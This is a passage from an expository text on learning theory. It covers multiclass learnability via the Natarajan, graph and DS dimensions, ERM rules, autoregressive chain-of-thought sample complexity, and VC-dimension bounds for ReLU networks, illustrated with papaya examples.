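The ghost-sample argument works for k labels as it stands, with one probability to add up for each labeling of the 2n papayas. Natarajan's lemma limits the number of labelings, which gives

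P( some h in H is misleading ) ≤ 4 (2n)^d k^(2d) exp(−nε²/8)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H at once,

|training error − true error| ≤ √( 8 (d ln(2n) + 2d ln k + ln(4/δ)) / n )

The bound depends on the number of labels, k, through the term 2d ln k. In the proof of the lemma, each of up to d inputs could have any of k(k − 1)/2 pairs of candidate labels. This gives a factor of k^(2d), whose logarithm is 2d ln k. The bound grows slowly with k. For the two ripeness thresholds, with d = 2, k = 3, 10,000 papayas and δ = 0.05, it is 0.15. A class with the same Natarajan dimension and 1,000 labels would have a bound of 0.20.

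This derivation counts more than necessary, because the argument depends only on which papayas a classifier gets wrong, not on which wrong label it returns. If the correct label is "ripe", then "unripe" and "overripe" are the same error. So we can replace each classifier h with a two-label function that takes an input and a proposed label, and returns 1 if h gives the input that label and 0 otherwise. Uniform convergence for H is then uniform convergence for this two-label class, and all the theorems of the last section apply to that class.

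The VC dimension of the new class equals the graph dimension of H. The new class shatters a set of input–label pairs if it produces every pattern of 1s and 0s on the set. No input can appear in two pairs of a shattered set, because no classifier gives one input two labels. The labels in the pairs therefore form a reference labeling, and the patterns of 1s and 0s are the patterns of agreement and disagreement with it in the definition of G-shattering.

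The graph dimension therefore governs uniform convergence, whatever the number of labels. For fixed δ, the largest gap in the class is of order √(d_G/n) in the worst case over distributions. The sample size needed to keep every gap below ε is of order

(d_G + log(1/δ)) / ε²

and no proof can lower this by more than a constant factor. Replacing d_G by its upper limit of 4.67 log₂(k) d_N gives the version in *Understanding Machine Learning*: a sample size of order

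(d log k + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough, where d is the Natarajan dimension. The term ln(2n) has disappeared, because the sharper two-label theorem removes it. The factor log k now comes entirely from the step between the two dimensions. If they happen to be equal, as they are for the two ripeness thresholds, we can leave it out.

### When a class with finitely many labels is learnable

A class with finite graph dimension is learnable, because uniform convergence makes ERM succeed by the same argument as for two labels. If the number of labels k is finite, a finite Natarajan dimension is enough, since the graph dimension d_G is at most 4.67 log₂(k) times the Natarajan dimension.

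Conversely, a learnable class must have finite Natarajan dimension. Daniely and colleagues prove this by turning any rule that learns H into a rule for two-label problems. Suppose H N-shatters d inputs, with candidate labelings f₁ and f₂. They take any problem of assigning 0 or 1 to d objects and match each object with one of the d inputs. They replace each 0 with the label that f₁ gives the matching input, and each 1 with the label that f₂ gives it. Whatever the correct zeros and ones are, some classifier in H fits the translated problem perfectly. They then run the learning rule for H and translate its predictions back, returning 1 where it predicts the label from f₂ and 0 everywhere else. The result is wrong only where the rule's prediction was wrong, so the rule needs at least as many examples as it takes to learn all two-label functions on d objects. In the agnostic case, that number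 is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which grows without limit as d does.

For finitely many labels, a class is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite. As with two labels, learnability is also equivalent to uniform convergence and to the success of every ERM rule. The equivalence holds in both the realizable and the agnostic case. In the realizable case, a sample size of order (d log(kd/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε suffices.

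The equivalence concerns only whether a finite sample size exists. The lower bound on the sample size for learning uses d_N, and the upper bound for ERM uses d_G. For the family of set names, d_N is 1 and d_G is log₂ k. If the number of labels is unbounded, d_G can be infinite while d_N stays at 1, and finite Natarajan dimension no longer guarantees learnability. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, find that both the Natarajan and the DS dimension play a role in that setting.

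### Classifiers that pick the highest score

Upper bounds on the Natarajan dimension are known for only a few function classes. *Upper bounds on the Natarajan dimensions of some function classes* (2022) gives bounds for decision trees, random forests and some neural networks. According to the paper, earlier results covered only linear classes and "reduction trees".

One general way to bound the Natarajan dimension is to count labelings. Suppose we build a k-label classifier from k two-label classifiers, each of which decides whether a different label applies. If they come from a class of VC dimension v, each can label m inputs in roughly m^v ways, so together they give at most about m^(vk) labelings. N-shattering the m inputs requires at least 2^m labelings, so m can be at most of order kv log(kv). *Understanding Machine Learning* proves this and remarks that the Natarajan dimension is often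 proportional to the number of parameters.

For linear classifiers, we can be much more precise. Suppose each input has p numerical features. A linear classifier has a weight vector w_c of p numbers for each label c. The score of label c on an input x is the inner product w_c · x, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score, or the smallest-numbered one if several tie. The last layer of an image classifier like ResNet-50 is essentially a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute.

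*Understanding Machine Learning* shows that the Natarajan dimension of this class is between (p − 1)(k − 1) and pk. To prove the upper bound, we join the k weight vectors into one vector of pk numbers. Which of two candidate labels scores higher on a given input then depends on which side of a hyperplane through the origin a certain point lies. If the class N-shatters m inputs, the half-spaces bounded by such hyperplanes shatter m points, so m is at most their VC dimension, which is pk.

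We can lower the limit to p(k − 1), because adding the same vector to every w_c changes no comparison between scores. This lets us set w₁ to zero, which leaves p(k − 1) free numbers. Pan and Li published this limit in 2026. Later that year, Liu and Li (2026), in *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors*, proved that the exact value is

p(k − 1) − 1

for p and k of at least 3, provided that no two labels have the same weight vector. For three features and three labels, the textbook range is 4 to 9, and the exact value is 5.

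### Five points in three dimensions

Liu and Li give an explicit set of five inputs for this case. The features might be a papaya's color, softness and size, measured relative to the average so they can be negative. We start with the weights w₁ = (0,0,0), w₂ = (1,0,0) and w₃ = (0,1,0). On each of the five inputs, two labels tie for the highest score and the third scores exactly one point lower. The two tied labels are the candidates for that input.

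For any choice between the candidates, let sᵢ be −1 if we want the smaller-numbered candidate on input i and +1 if we want the larger-numbered one. Then keep w₁ at zero and use

w₂ = (1, 0, 0) + (1/20)·(s₁ − s₃ − s₅, −s₁, s₂ − s₁)

w₃ = (0, 1, 0) + (1/20)·(−s₃, 0, s₄ − s₃)

For example, suppose we want the labels 2, 1, 1, 3, 3. The signs are +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, so w₂ = (1.05, −0.05, −0.10) and w₃ = (0.05, 1, 0.10).

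| Input | Candidates | Starting scores of labels 1, 2, 3 | Adjusted scores | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1, 0) | 1 or 2 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0.05, −1 | 2 |
| (0, −1, 1) | 1 or 2 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, −0.05, −0.90 | 1 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 1 or 3 | 0, −1, 0 | 0, −1.05, −0.05 | 1 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1 or 3 | 0, −1, 0 | 0, −1.15, 0.05 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 or 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1.00, 1.05 | 3 |

The same formulas work for all 32 choices. On input i, the score of the larger-numbered candidate minus that of the smaller-numbered one is sᵢ/20, and the third label's score is at least 0.7 below both. The class therefore N-shatters the five inputs.

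The general construction treats the k starting weight vectors as the corners of a solid with flat faces (or, for three labels, of a triangle). For each edge, the labels at its two ends tie for the highest score on some inputs, and p − 1 of these inputs can be linearly independent. Small changes to the weights break the ties. The weights can change in pk independent ways, but p + 1 of these leave every tie in place, namely p shifts of the whole solid and one change in its size. That leaves pk − p − 1 = p(k − 1) − 1 independent comparisons. With only two features, the solid becomes a polygon with k edges and one input per edge, which gives k inputs in total. This matches the exact value that Pan and Li found for two features and at least three labels.

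### Why one more point is impossible

To prove the upper bound, Liu and Li suppose that the class N-shatters m = p(k − 1) inputs and derive a contradiction. Each input has two candidate labels. The score of the larger-numbered label minus the score of the smaller-numbered one must be positive if the classifier returns the larger-numbered label, and zero or negative if it returns the smaller-numbered one.

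These m differences are linearly independent functions of the weights. If some combination of them were always zero, with at least one positive coefficient, we could choose weights that select the larger-numbered candidate wherever the coefficient is positive and the smaller-numbered one wherever it is negative. Every term would then be at least zero and one would be positive, so the sum could not be zero. This also proves Pan and Li's limit, because there are only p(k − 1) free weights. With exactly p(k − 1) inputs, each list of m differences corresponds to exactly one choice of weights.

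We now take a cube in m dimensions, with one corner for each of the 2^m choices between candidates. We assign each corner weights that produce its choice, and assign every other point a weighted average of the corners' weights. The m score differences given by the weights at each point map that point into m-dimensional space. We then ask how the image of the cube's surface lies around the origin.

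On one hand, it must wrap around the origin once. On the face of the cube where every corner chooses the larger-numbered candidate for input i, the i-th difference is positive. On the opposite face, it is zero or negative. So the image of each face stays on roughly the same side as the face itself, and we can deform the image into the original surface without crossing the origin. (This requires that no point on the surface maps to the origin itself, which Liu and Li prove by induction on the number of features.)

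However, the image misses an entire direction. With at least three labels, Liu and Li construct weights u for which the label with the strictly highest score on each of the m inputs is neither of the two candidates. Any point on the surface lies on a face whose corners all agree on the label for some input i. The same candidate therefore has the highest score on that input at every corner, and averaging preserves this, so the weights at that point can't be u or any positive multiple of it. But a surface that wraps once around the origin meets every ray from it, just as a loop of string around a pole crosses every line of sight from the pole, which gives a contradiction.

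The condition that the weight vectors differ is essential. Take three features, three labels and the six inputs that have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1. Let the candidate labels be 1 and 2 where that feature is 1, and 1 and 3 where it is −1. If we allow identical weight vectors, a linear classifier can choose between the candidates independently for each input, so the dimension is 6. To return label 1 on both inputs of an opposite pair, label 1 must have both the highest and the lowest weight on that feature, so all three weights on it must be equal. Returning label 1 on all six inputs therefore requires three identical weight vectors, and the tie rule then returns label 1 everywhere. If we forbid identical weight vectors, this is the only one of the 64 labelings that a linear classifier can't produce.

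The exact dimension still doesn't determine how many examples every ERM rule needs for a linear class. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) proves that for some linear classes, certain ERM rules need more examples than the best learner, by a factor that depends on the number of labels. It also gives computationally efficient learners that avoid this factor for linear classes.

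## When the number of labels is unbounded

The previous section's bound on the ratio of the graph dimension to the Natarajan dimension grows with the number of labels, so it no longer limits the ratio when there are infinitely many. Cohen and colleagues give recommender systems and language as examples of label sets that are never complete, because new products and new words keep appearing. In this setting, a class can be learnable even though uniform convergence fails, and one ERM rule can succeed where another fails.

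### One class, two ERM rules

The classifiers from the last section that return the names of sets are enough to show this. Suppose there are infinitely many distinguishable papayas. A dealer owns a set A of them and puts a sticker with the name of the whole set on each papaya in A. The other papayas have no sticker. The learner must predict which sticker, if any, a papaya has. H contains a classifier h_A for every set A that is finite or leaves out only finitely many papayas.

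The Natarajan dimension is still 1, but the graph dimension, which equals the number of papayas, is now infinite. Uniform convergence also fails. Suppose the dealer owns nothing and a sample of size n is drawn uniformly from N papayas. The classifier for the set of all papayas outside the sample has a training error of 0, but its true error is at least 1 − n/N, which is close to 1 when N is much larger than n.

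Daniely and colleagues compare two ERM rules for this class in the realizable case. The good rule returns h_A if a sticker in the sample names A, and otherwise predicts that no papaya has a sticker. It can be wrong only if the sample contains no stickers, and then its true error is the probability of drawing a papaya from A. If that probability is above ε, the chance that none of the n examples is in A is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 60 papayas.

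The bad rule does the same when the sample contains a sticker. When there is none, it returns the classifier that names every papaya outside the sample. This classifier fits the sample perfectly, but if the dealer owns nothing, it is wrong on every papaya outside the sample. The rule needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples when there are d papayas, and no sample size is enough when there are infinitely many. To prove this, Daniely and colleagues give one papaya probability 1 − 2ε and divide the remaining 2ε equally among the others. The rule's error then stays above ε until about half of the rare papayas have appeared in the sample. With 1,000 rare papayas and ε = 0.05, this typically takes about 6,900 examples.

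Every class of Natarajan dimension at least 2 has some ERM rule that needs on the order of d_G/ε examples, where d_G is the graph dimension. The graph dimension therefore reflects how many examples the worst ERM rule needs, and the best may need far fewer.

The good rule works because, whatever the correct classifier is, the rule can return only that classifier or the one that never predicts a sticker. The ghost-sample argument can therefore count only the labelings of 2n examples that the rule can return after seeing half of them, instead of all the labelings that H produces. If the rule predicts only labels that appear in its sample, at most 2n labels are involved, and Natarajan's lemma applies with 2n in place of k. In the realizable case, the error is then of order (d_N ln n + ln(1/δ))/n, however many labels there are.

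Daniely and colleagues conjectured that every class has an ERM rule about this good. The conjecture turned out to be false.

### Leaving the class

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz found the first counterexamples by removing classifiers from the sticker class. Suppose there are d papayas and the learner knows that the dealer owns exactly half of them, so H no longer contains the classifier that never predicts a sticker. If all the examples come from the half that the dealer does not own, the learner sees no stickers. A learner that has to return a member of H must still choose some set of d/2 papayas as the dealer's, and it will be wrong on every papaya in that set that the dealer doesn't own. To do well, it has to work out almost exactly which papayas the dealer owns, which takes on the order of d/ε examples.

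An *improper* learner, which may return a classifier outside H, can predict that there are never any stickers, which is correct on all of these examples. If it uses the good rule from the full sticker class, it needs only ln(1/δ)/ε examples for any distribution. An infinite version of the example is learnable, but only by an improper learner, so every ERM rule fails on it.

This is odd, since the learner knows that the correct classifier is in H and still does better by returning one outside H. It also means that a general theory of learning with many labels can't be a theory of ERM.

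### Pseudo-cubes

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also proposed a new dimension, the *DS dimension*. We write the labels that a classifier gives to d inputs as a vector of length d. A *pseudo-cube* is a finite, nonempty set of such vectors in which, for each vector and each input, some other vector in the set differs from it only on that input. The DS dimension of H is the largest d for which the vectors that H produces on some d inputs contain a pseudo-cube, or infinity if there is no largest d.

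With two labels, a pseudo-cube must contain all 2^d vectors, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension. With more labels, a set that H N-shatters gives a pseudo-cube with two labels per input, but others exist. The smallest pseudo-cube that doesn't contain one of these two-label pseudo-cubes has six vectors on two inputs: (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1).

| | x₁ gets 1 | x₁ gets 2 | x₁ gets 3 |
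|---|---|---|---|
| **x₂ gets 1** | ● | | ● |
| **x₂ gets 2** | ● | ● | |
| **x₂ gets 3** | | ● | ● |

Every row and every column has two marked cells, so each vector has a neighbor in both directions, and the DS dimension is 2. But any two columns are both marked in only one row, so no four marked cells form the corners of a rectangle, and the Natarajan dimension is 1.

If we rename the labels 1, 2 and 3 of x₂ as 2, 3 and 1, the six vectors become the ways to put two papayas into different crates when there are three crates. One crate is always free, and moving either papaya into it gives a neighbor. Xiaoyu Li (2026) studies such problems in *Learning a Group Element from Its Action*. For m papayas and m crates with one papaya in each, the DS dimension is m − 1 and the Natarajan dimension is m/2, rounded down. Li attributes the difference to the fact that the order of moves can affect the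 result. In the original labels, starting from (1,1) and changing x₁ first gives (3,1) and then (3,3), while changing x₂ first gives (1,2) and then (2,2). In a pseudo-cube where each vector has exactly one neighbor in each direction, the order never matters if and only if the pseudo-cube splits into ordinary two-label cubes. ERM works well on the crate problem, where every ERM rule has an expected error of at most (m − 1)/(n + 1) after n examples.

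The sticker class has DS dimension 1, which is small, as it should be, even though the graph dimension is infinite. A vector that contains a set's name has no neighbor in any other direction, because the name fixes the rest of the vector. In general, the DS dimension lies between the Natarajan and graph dimensions.

### Why neighbors make learning hard

Suppose the correct labels of d inputs form a vector drawn at random from a pseudo-cube, and the learner has seen all but one of the labels. At least one other vector in the pseudo-cube agrees with the labels seen so far, so the learner gets the last one wrong with probability at least one half. Similar arguments show that any learner needs on the order of DS/ε examples, even in the realizable case.

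In the other direction, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz analyzed an improper learner called the *one-inclusion algorithm*. It receives n inputs with the labels of all but one, and lists every vector of labels that H can produce on the n inputs. For each input, it groups together the vectors that agree on all the other inputs, and it picks a winner in each group in advance. The labels it has seen determine which group contains the correct vector, and it predicts the missing label from that group's winner. If the hidden input is equally likely to be any of the n, the probability of a wrong prediction is the number of groups in which the correct vector loses, divided by n. The algorithm therefore picks the winners to minimize the largest number of losses for any vector. In the six-vector example, there are six groups of two, and the winners can be picked so that each vector loses exactly once. The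 error is then 1/2, the best possible.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that, for every n, the average number of groups in which a vector has a neighbor is at most a constant times the DS dimension. If they are right, the losses would also be at most a constant times the DS dimension, and the error would be of order DS/n.

*A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class is learnable if and only if its DS dimension is finite, whatever the number of labels. The paper's learner first finds a short list of candidate labels for each input and then learns to choose from the list. In the realizable case, it uses d^1.5/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the DS dimension and ε is the target error.

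They also proved that some classes of Natarajan dimension 1 cannot be learned. The proof needed pseudo-cubes of every dimension that contain no rectangle. Combining copies of the six-vector example is not enough, because two copies side by side have DS dimension 4 but Natarajan dimension 2, and adding more copies keeps the same ratio. According to the abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Computer Science/Discrete Mathematics Seminar II*, the proof relies on a difficult construction by Januszkiewicz and Świątkowski in geometric group theory.

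### Two dimensions in the agnostic case

After this result the Natarajan dimension seemed to matter only for finite label sets. But Cohen and colleagues showed in November 2025 that it still determines how many examples an agnostic learner needs when ε is small. Up to logarithmic factors, their learner needs

Nat/ε² + DS^1.5/ε

examples for fixed δ, where Nat is the Natarajan dimension. It works in two stages. The first uses about DS^1.5/ε examples to give each input a short menu of labels. The second uses about Nat/ε² examples to learn a classifier that chooses from the menu. Since the menu is finite, the sample size for the second stage depends on the Natarajan dimension and the logarithm of the menu's length.

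The hard part is finding a suitable menu. A menu can be unsuitable even if it contains the correct label more often than the best classifier in H returns it, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. Suppose the label is 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise one of 1,000 other labels, all equally likely, and H consists of the 1,001 constant classifiers. The best of them always returns 0 and is right a third of the time. A menu of the other 1,000 labels contains the correct one two-thirds of the time, but a classifier that chooses from this menu is right only once in 1,500 cases.

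The menu must instead contain the best classifier's label on almost every input where that label is correct. The examples that the best classifier gets right form a realizable problem, but the learner can't identify them. Cohen and colleagues get around this with a *compression scheme*, a learning rule whose output depends on only a few of its examples. They run the scheme on every small subset of the sample, which gives a large but finite collection of classifiers. One of these almost always agrees with the best classifier where the best classifier is right. The learner then goes through fresh examples one at a time. At each step it draws a classifier from the collection at random and adjusts the odds for later draws according to whether any classifier drawn so far gives the correct label. An input's menu consists of every label that at least one drawn classifier gives it.

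The number of examples needed grows with a different power of 1/ε in each stage. In the first, a menu fails if it misses the correct label on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and such a failure will show up within about 1/ε examples. The second stage compares classifiers that all make errors, and distinguishing an error rate of, say, 30% from one of 30% + ε takes about 1/ε² examples, as does detecting a bias of size ε in a coin.

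For small enough ε, the term with 1/ε² is larger. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a class with Natarajan dimension 10 and DS dimension 100 makes both terms 100,000 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001, the Natarajan term is 10 million and the DS term is 1 million. If the DS dimension is infinite, the class can't be learned, whatever its Natarajan dimension.

### From DS^1.5 to DS

The known lower bound had DS where the upper bound had DS^1.5. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, closed this gap in April 2026 by proving the 2014 conjecture. In the realizable case,

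9.64 (DS + ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The agnostic sample size becomes Nat/ε² + DS/ε for fixed δ, up to logarithmic factors, which is also optimal. In the example with dimensions 10 and 100, the Natarajan term now dominates for every ε below 0.1.

The proof starts from a result in *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets*. Let W be the set of vectors that a class of DS dimension d produces on n inputs, with the k labels written as numbers. The real-valued functions on W form a vector space of dimension |W|. The earlier paper shows that this space is spanned by products of powers of the labels in which each product involves at most d inputs. Counting these products gives the bound promised in the last section:

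number of labelings ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1)(k − 1) + … + C(n,d)(k − 1)^d

With two inputs, 1,000 labels and DS dimension 1, at most 1,999 of the million cells can be marked. Marking one full row and one full column reaches this limit. With Natarajan dimension 1, the limit is on the order of 32,000 cells.

Pabbaraju picks |W| of the products that form a basis and counts how many involve a given input i. Let Nᵢ be the number of groups of vectors that agree on every input except possibly i. A product that doesn't involve i has the same value throughout each group, so at most Nᵢ products in the basis can leave i out, and at least |W| − Nᵢ involve it. Each group has one winner, so |W| − Nᵢ is also the number of losses in these groups. Each of the |W| products involves at most d inputs, so the losses across all inputs total at most d|W|, an average of at most d per vector. The same bound on the average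 holds for every finite subset of W, so the one-inclusion algorithm can pick winners such that no vector loses more than d times, and its error is at most d/n.

To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, the final learner runs the one-inclusion algorithm on longer and longer initial parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. This result about the number of examples is theoretical, because the one-inclusion algorithm is generally too slow to run. The formula can also give more examples than an easy class needs. For the sticker class with ε = δ = 0.05, it gives about 900, while the good ERM rule needs 60.

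### Next tokens and whole sequences

An image classifier with 1,000 labels is well within the finite theory, and so is a language model that predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the graph dimension is at most 78 times the Natarajan dimension, so a bad ERM rule needs more examples than a good one by only a limited factor. But if we treat a whole text of 1,000 tokens as one label, there are 10^5,000 possible labels, and the factor of 78 becomes about 78,000. Bounds that depend on log k then grow in proportion to the length of the text.

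The same next-token rule generates all the labels in a sequence, however, so they are not arbitrary. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study how much this helps the learner. An unknown rule from a class F takes a prompt, appends a token, and repeats this on the longer string, for T steps in total. The learner has to predict the last token. In *end-to-end* training it sees only prompts and last tokens, while in *chain-of-thought* training it also sees the intermediate tokens.

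End-to-end training can require a large sample even if F is simple. In one of the paper's examples, the tokens are 0 and 1, and each rule in F has its own infinite string of bits. If the text so far is the beginning of that string, the rule returns the next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. This class has VC dimension 1. Now consider the T prompts made of one zero, two zeros, and so on up to T zeros, and the strings that begin with T zeros. After T steps, the last token for the prompt with j zeros is bit T + j of the string. These T bits can be anything, so the class of end-to-end predictors shatters all T prompts. Its VC dimension is exactly T, and the required sample size grows linearly with the length of the generated sequence. Other classes have almost any growth rate between constant and linear.

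With chain-of-thought training, the sample size doesn't depend on T if F has finite VC dimension. Each generated sequence supplies T ordinary examples of the next-token rule, and Hanneke and colleagues compress these examples into a few of the original sequences. Their argument works for any finite vocabulary, but their bound contains a second dimension that can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension.

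In July 2026, Zhiyuan Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed this second dimension and the restriction to finite vocabularies. Here the learner has to predict the entire sequence, and one wrong token makes the whole prediction wrong. The number of examples needed is still of order

(DS + log(1/δ)) / ε

where DS is the dimension of the next-token class. In the worst case, then, learning whole sequences takes no more examples than learning single tokens, up to a constant factor.

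The class of whole sequences can have a larger DS dimension than F, which rules out the obvious proof. Li gives a finite example, found with help from ChatGPT, in which the dimension rises from 2 to at least 3. The actual proof uses a stricter kind of pseudo-cube, in which every group of vectors that agree on all inputs but one has an even number of members. Two different sequences generated from the same prompt must diverge at some token, and Li uses this to turn an even pseudo-cube of sequences into an even pseudo-cube of single tokens with the same dimension. The even version is strict enough for this step to work, and it still limits the losses of the one-inclusion algorithm.

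The choice of learning rule matters here too. Li considers a special case in which one function labels every item in a list of up to T items. Picking at random among all the functions that fit the training lists can require log T times as many examples as the best learner needs. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had found a similar difference for linear classifiers that read t-letter words from images. Some ERM rules need a number of examples that grows with log t, while the number the best learner needs does not depend on t.

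All these results on sequences assume that one deterministic rule in F produced every training sequence without error. Real language models usually pick tokens at random, and the text they learn from has many authors. Hanneke and colleagues also point out that a theorem can have several valid proofs, but this theory counts only one output as correct. Li leaves noisy sequences, randomized rules and efficient algorithms as open problems.

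## How large these dimensions are for deep networks

A short geometric argument gives the VC dimension of rectangles or half-planes. Nobody has found such an argument for a network with 50 layers, so theorists bound its dimension from above and below. They prove the upper bound by counting labelings, and they show that some networks come close to it by constructing networks that shatter many inputs.

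A network consists of *units* arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant (which also counts as a weight), and applies an *activation function* to the total, s. A threshold unit returns 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise. A *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), the kind used in ResNet-50, returns s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid unit returns 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as s increases.

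### Polynomials in the weights

To count labelings, we hold m inputs fixed and vary the network's weights, which is the reverse of ordinary use.

Suppose a small network judges papayas by their softness x, measured relative to the average so that it can be negative. It has two ReLUs and four weights, and its output is

w₃ · max(0, w₁x) + w₄ · max(0, w₂x)

A papaya gets the label "tasty" if the output is positive. The table gives the output for a soft papaya and a hard one.

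| Weights | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ > 0, w₂ > 0 | w₁w₃ + w₂w₄ | 0 |
| w₁ > 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | w₁w₃ | −w₂w₄ |
| w₁ ≤ 0, w₂ > 0 | w₂w₄ | −w₁w₃ |
| w₁ ≤ 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | −w₁w₃ − w₂w₄ |

The signs of w₁ and w₂ divide the space of possible weights into four regions. Within each region, every output is a single polynomial in the weights. In the region where w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, the two outputs can have any combination of signs, so the network shatters the two papayas. Doubling x only doubles the output, so all papayas softer than average get the same label, and so do all the harder ones. The network therefore can't shatter three papayas, and its VC dimension is 2, although it has four weights.

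For a larger network, we need a limit on how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can have, where a sign pattern records which of them are positive. With one variable this is easy. Polynomials of degree at most D have at most D roots each (unless they are zero everywhere), so m of them have at most mD roots in total. The signs can change only at the roots, so there are at most 2mD + 1 patterns: one for each root and one for each interval between or beyond them. Hugh Warren proved a version for any number of variables in 1968. *Warren's lemma*, in a slightly improved form, says that m polynomials of degree at most D in W variables, with m at least W, have at most

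2 (2emD/W)^W

sign patterns. This grows like a polynomial in m of degree W, much like the limit in the Sauer–Shelah lemma, but with the number of variables in place of the VC dimension.

*Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) uses Warren's lemma to prove a general bound on the VC dimension. Suppose a classifier has W real parameters, and its label depends only on which of s polynomial equations or inequalities of degree at most D hold. Then m inputs give ms polynomials in the parameters. If the classifier can shatter the inputs, these polynomials have at least 2^m sign patterns, but by Warren's lemma they have far fewer once m is large. Solving for m shows that the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(8eDs). An upright rectangle has four parameters and four inequalities of degree 1, so the bound is 51, while the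 true value is 4.

Goldberg and Jerrum also proved a version for programs. If a program with W real parameters decides the label in t steps of arithmetic and comparison, the VC dimension is at most of order Wt. A ReLU network takes on the order of W steps to run, so its VC dimension is at most of order W². The program may not round numbers down or use the sine function. If it could compute a sine in one step, the one-parameter class sign(sin(ωx)) would be a counterexample. Their intuition is that the amount of information a program can extract from a real number is proportional to the time it takes.

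### One layer at a time

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) improved on the W² bound by dividing the weight space one layer at a time.

In the first layer, each unit's sum is a polynomial of degree 1 in the weights. If the layer has u₁ units, the m inputs give m·u₁ such polynomials, and their signs cut the weight space into regions. Within a region, we know which ReLUs are on and which are off for each input. A ReLU that is on passes its polynomial to the next layer, and one that is off passes zero. The second layer multiplies these polynomials by further weights, which gives polynomials of degree 2, and their signs cut each region into smaller ones. In layer i, the polynomials have degree at most i. They can involve all the weights up to and including that layer, and we write Wᵢ for the number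 of those weights. At the last layer, the sign of the output is the label. Multiplying the limits from Warren's lemma gives

number of labelings ≤ ∏ 2 (2e·m·i·uᵢ / Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ), with the product taken over i = 1, …, L

If the network shatters the m inputs, this must be at least 2^m. Taking logarithms shows that m is at most W₁ + … + W_L times a factor of order log W. Since each Wᵢ is at most W, the VC dimension is at most of order WL log W.

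This sum counts each weight once for its own layer and once for every later layer. Bartlett and colleagues define the *effective depth* as the average number of times a weight is counted. It is close to L if most of the weights are near the input, and close to 1 if most are near the output.

Within a region, every threshold unit has a constant output of 0 or 1, so the next layer's polynomials involve only that layer's own weights. Each weight is therefore counted only once, and the VC dimension is at most of order W log W, regardless of depth. At the other extreme, if each unit squares its sum, the degree of the polynomials doubles with every layer and reaches about 2^L. Taking the logarithm of the degree adds another factor of L, so the bound is of order WL² + WL log W.

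Pardo and Sebastián (2025), in *Erzeugungsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with Rational Activation Function*, do a similar count using intersection theory, a branch of algebraic geometry. Their count covers activation functions that are quotients of polynomials, and it works over fields such as the complex numbers, where a sign has no meaning. They prove that the VC dimension is at most the dimension of the parameter space, up to logarithmic factors.

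### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

The bound for ReLUs is nearly the best possible, because some networks can store many labels in a single weight. For example, we can store the labels 1, 0 and 1 by setting a weight to the binary number 0.101, which is 0.625 in decimal. To read the labels, we double the weight and get 1.25. This is at least 1, so the first label is 1, and we subtract 1 to leave 0.25. Doubling gives 0.5, which is less than 1, so the second label is 0. Doubling again gives 1, so the third label is 1.

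Each input to the network specifies one weight and one digit position. The first layer selects the weight, the later layers extract its digits in turn, and the output is the digit at the specified position. With N storage weights of q digits each, the network can produce any labels on the Nq inputs, so it shatters them. If each digit takes a fixed number of layers, q can be of order L and N of order W, which gives a VC dimension of order WL.

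Bartlett and colleagues gained another logarithmic factor by reading r digits at once. The first r digits of a number between 0 and 1 depend on which of 2^r equal intervals contains it. Small groups of ReLUs can test all the intervals in parallel, at a cost of five layers and roughly (11 + r)2^r weights. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of an interval. But numbers with q digits leave gaps between them, and the network's output can climb steeply within a gap. The resulting VC dimension is of order WL log(W/L). The largest VC dimension of any ReLU network with W weights and L layers therefore lies between

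c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W

for some constants c and C.

ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights and 50 layers. In a network of this size, the construction fits into 48 layers if we read 13 digits at a time. It stores 117 labels in each of 23.8 million weights and uses the other 1.8 million mainly to read those labels, so the network shatters about 2.8 billion inputs. The upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues, with its constants included, is about 50 billion for any ordinary ReLU network of this size.

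They also proved that storing digits can't give a dimension larger than this by more than a constant factor. The last binary digit of a whole number is 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd, so it changes 2^q − 1 times as the number goes from 0 to 2^q − 1. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces, at most of order (W/L)^L of them. So it can read the last of q digits only if q is at most of order L log(W/L).

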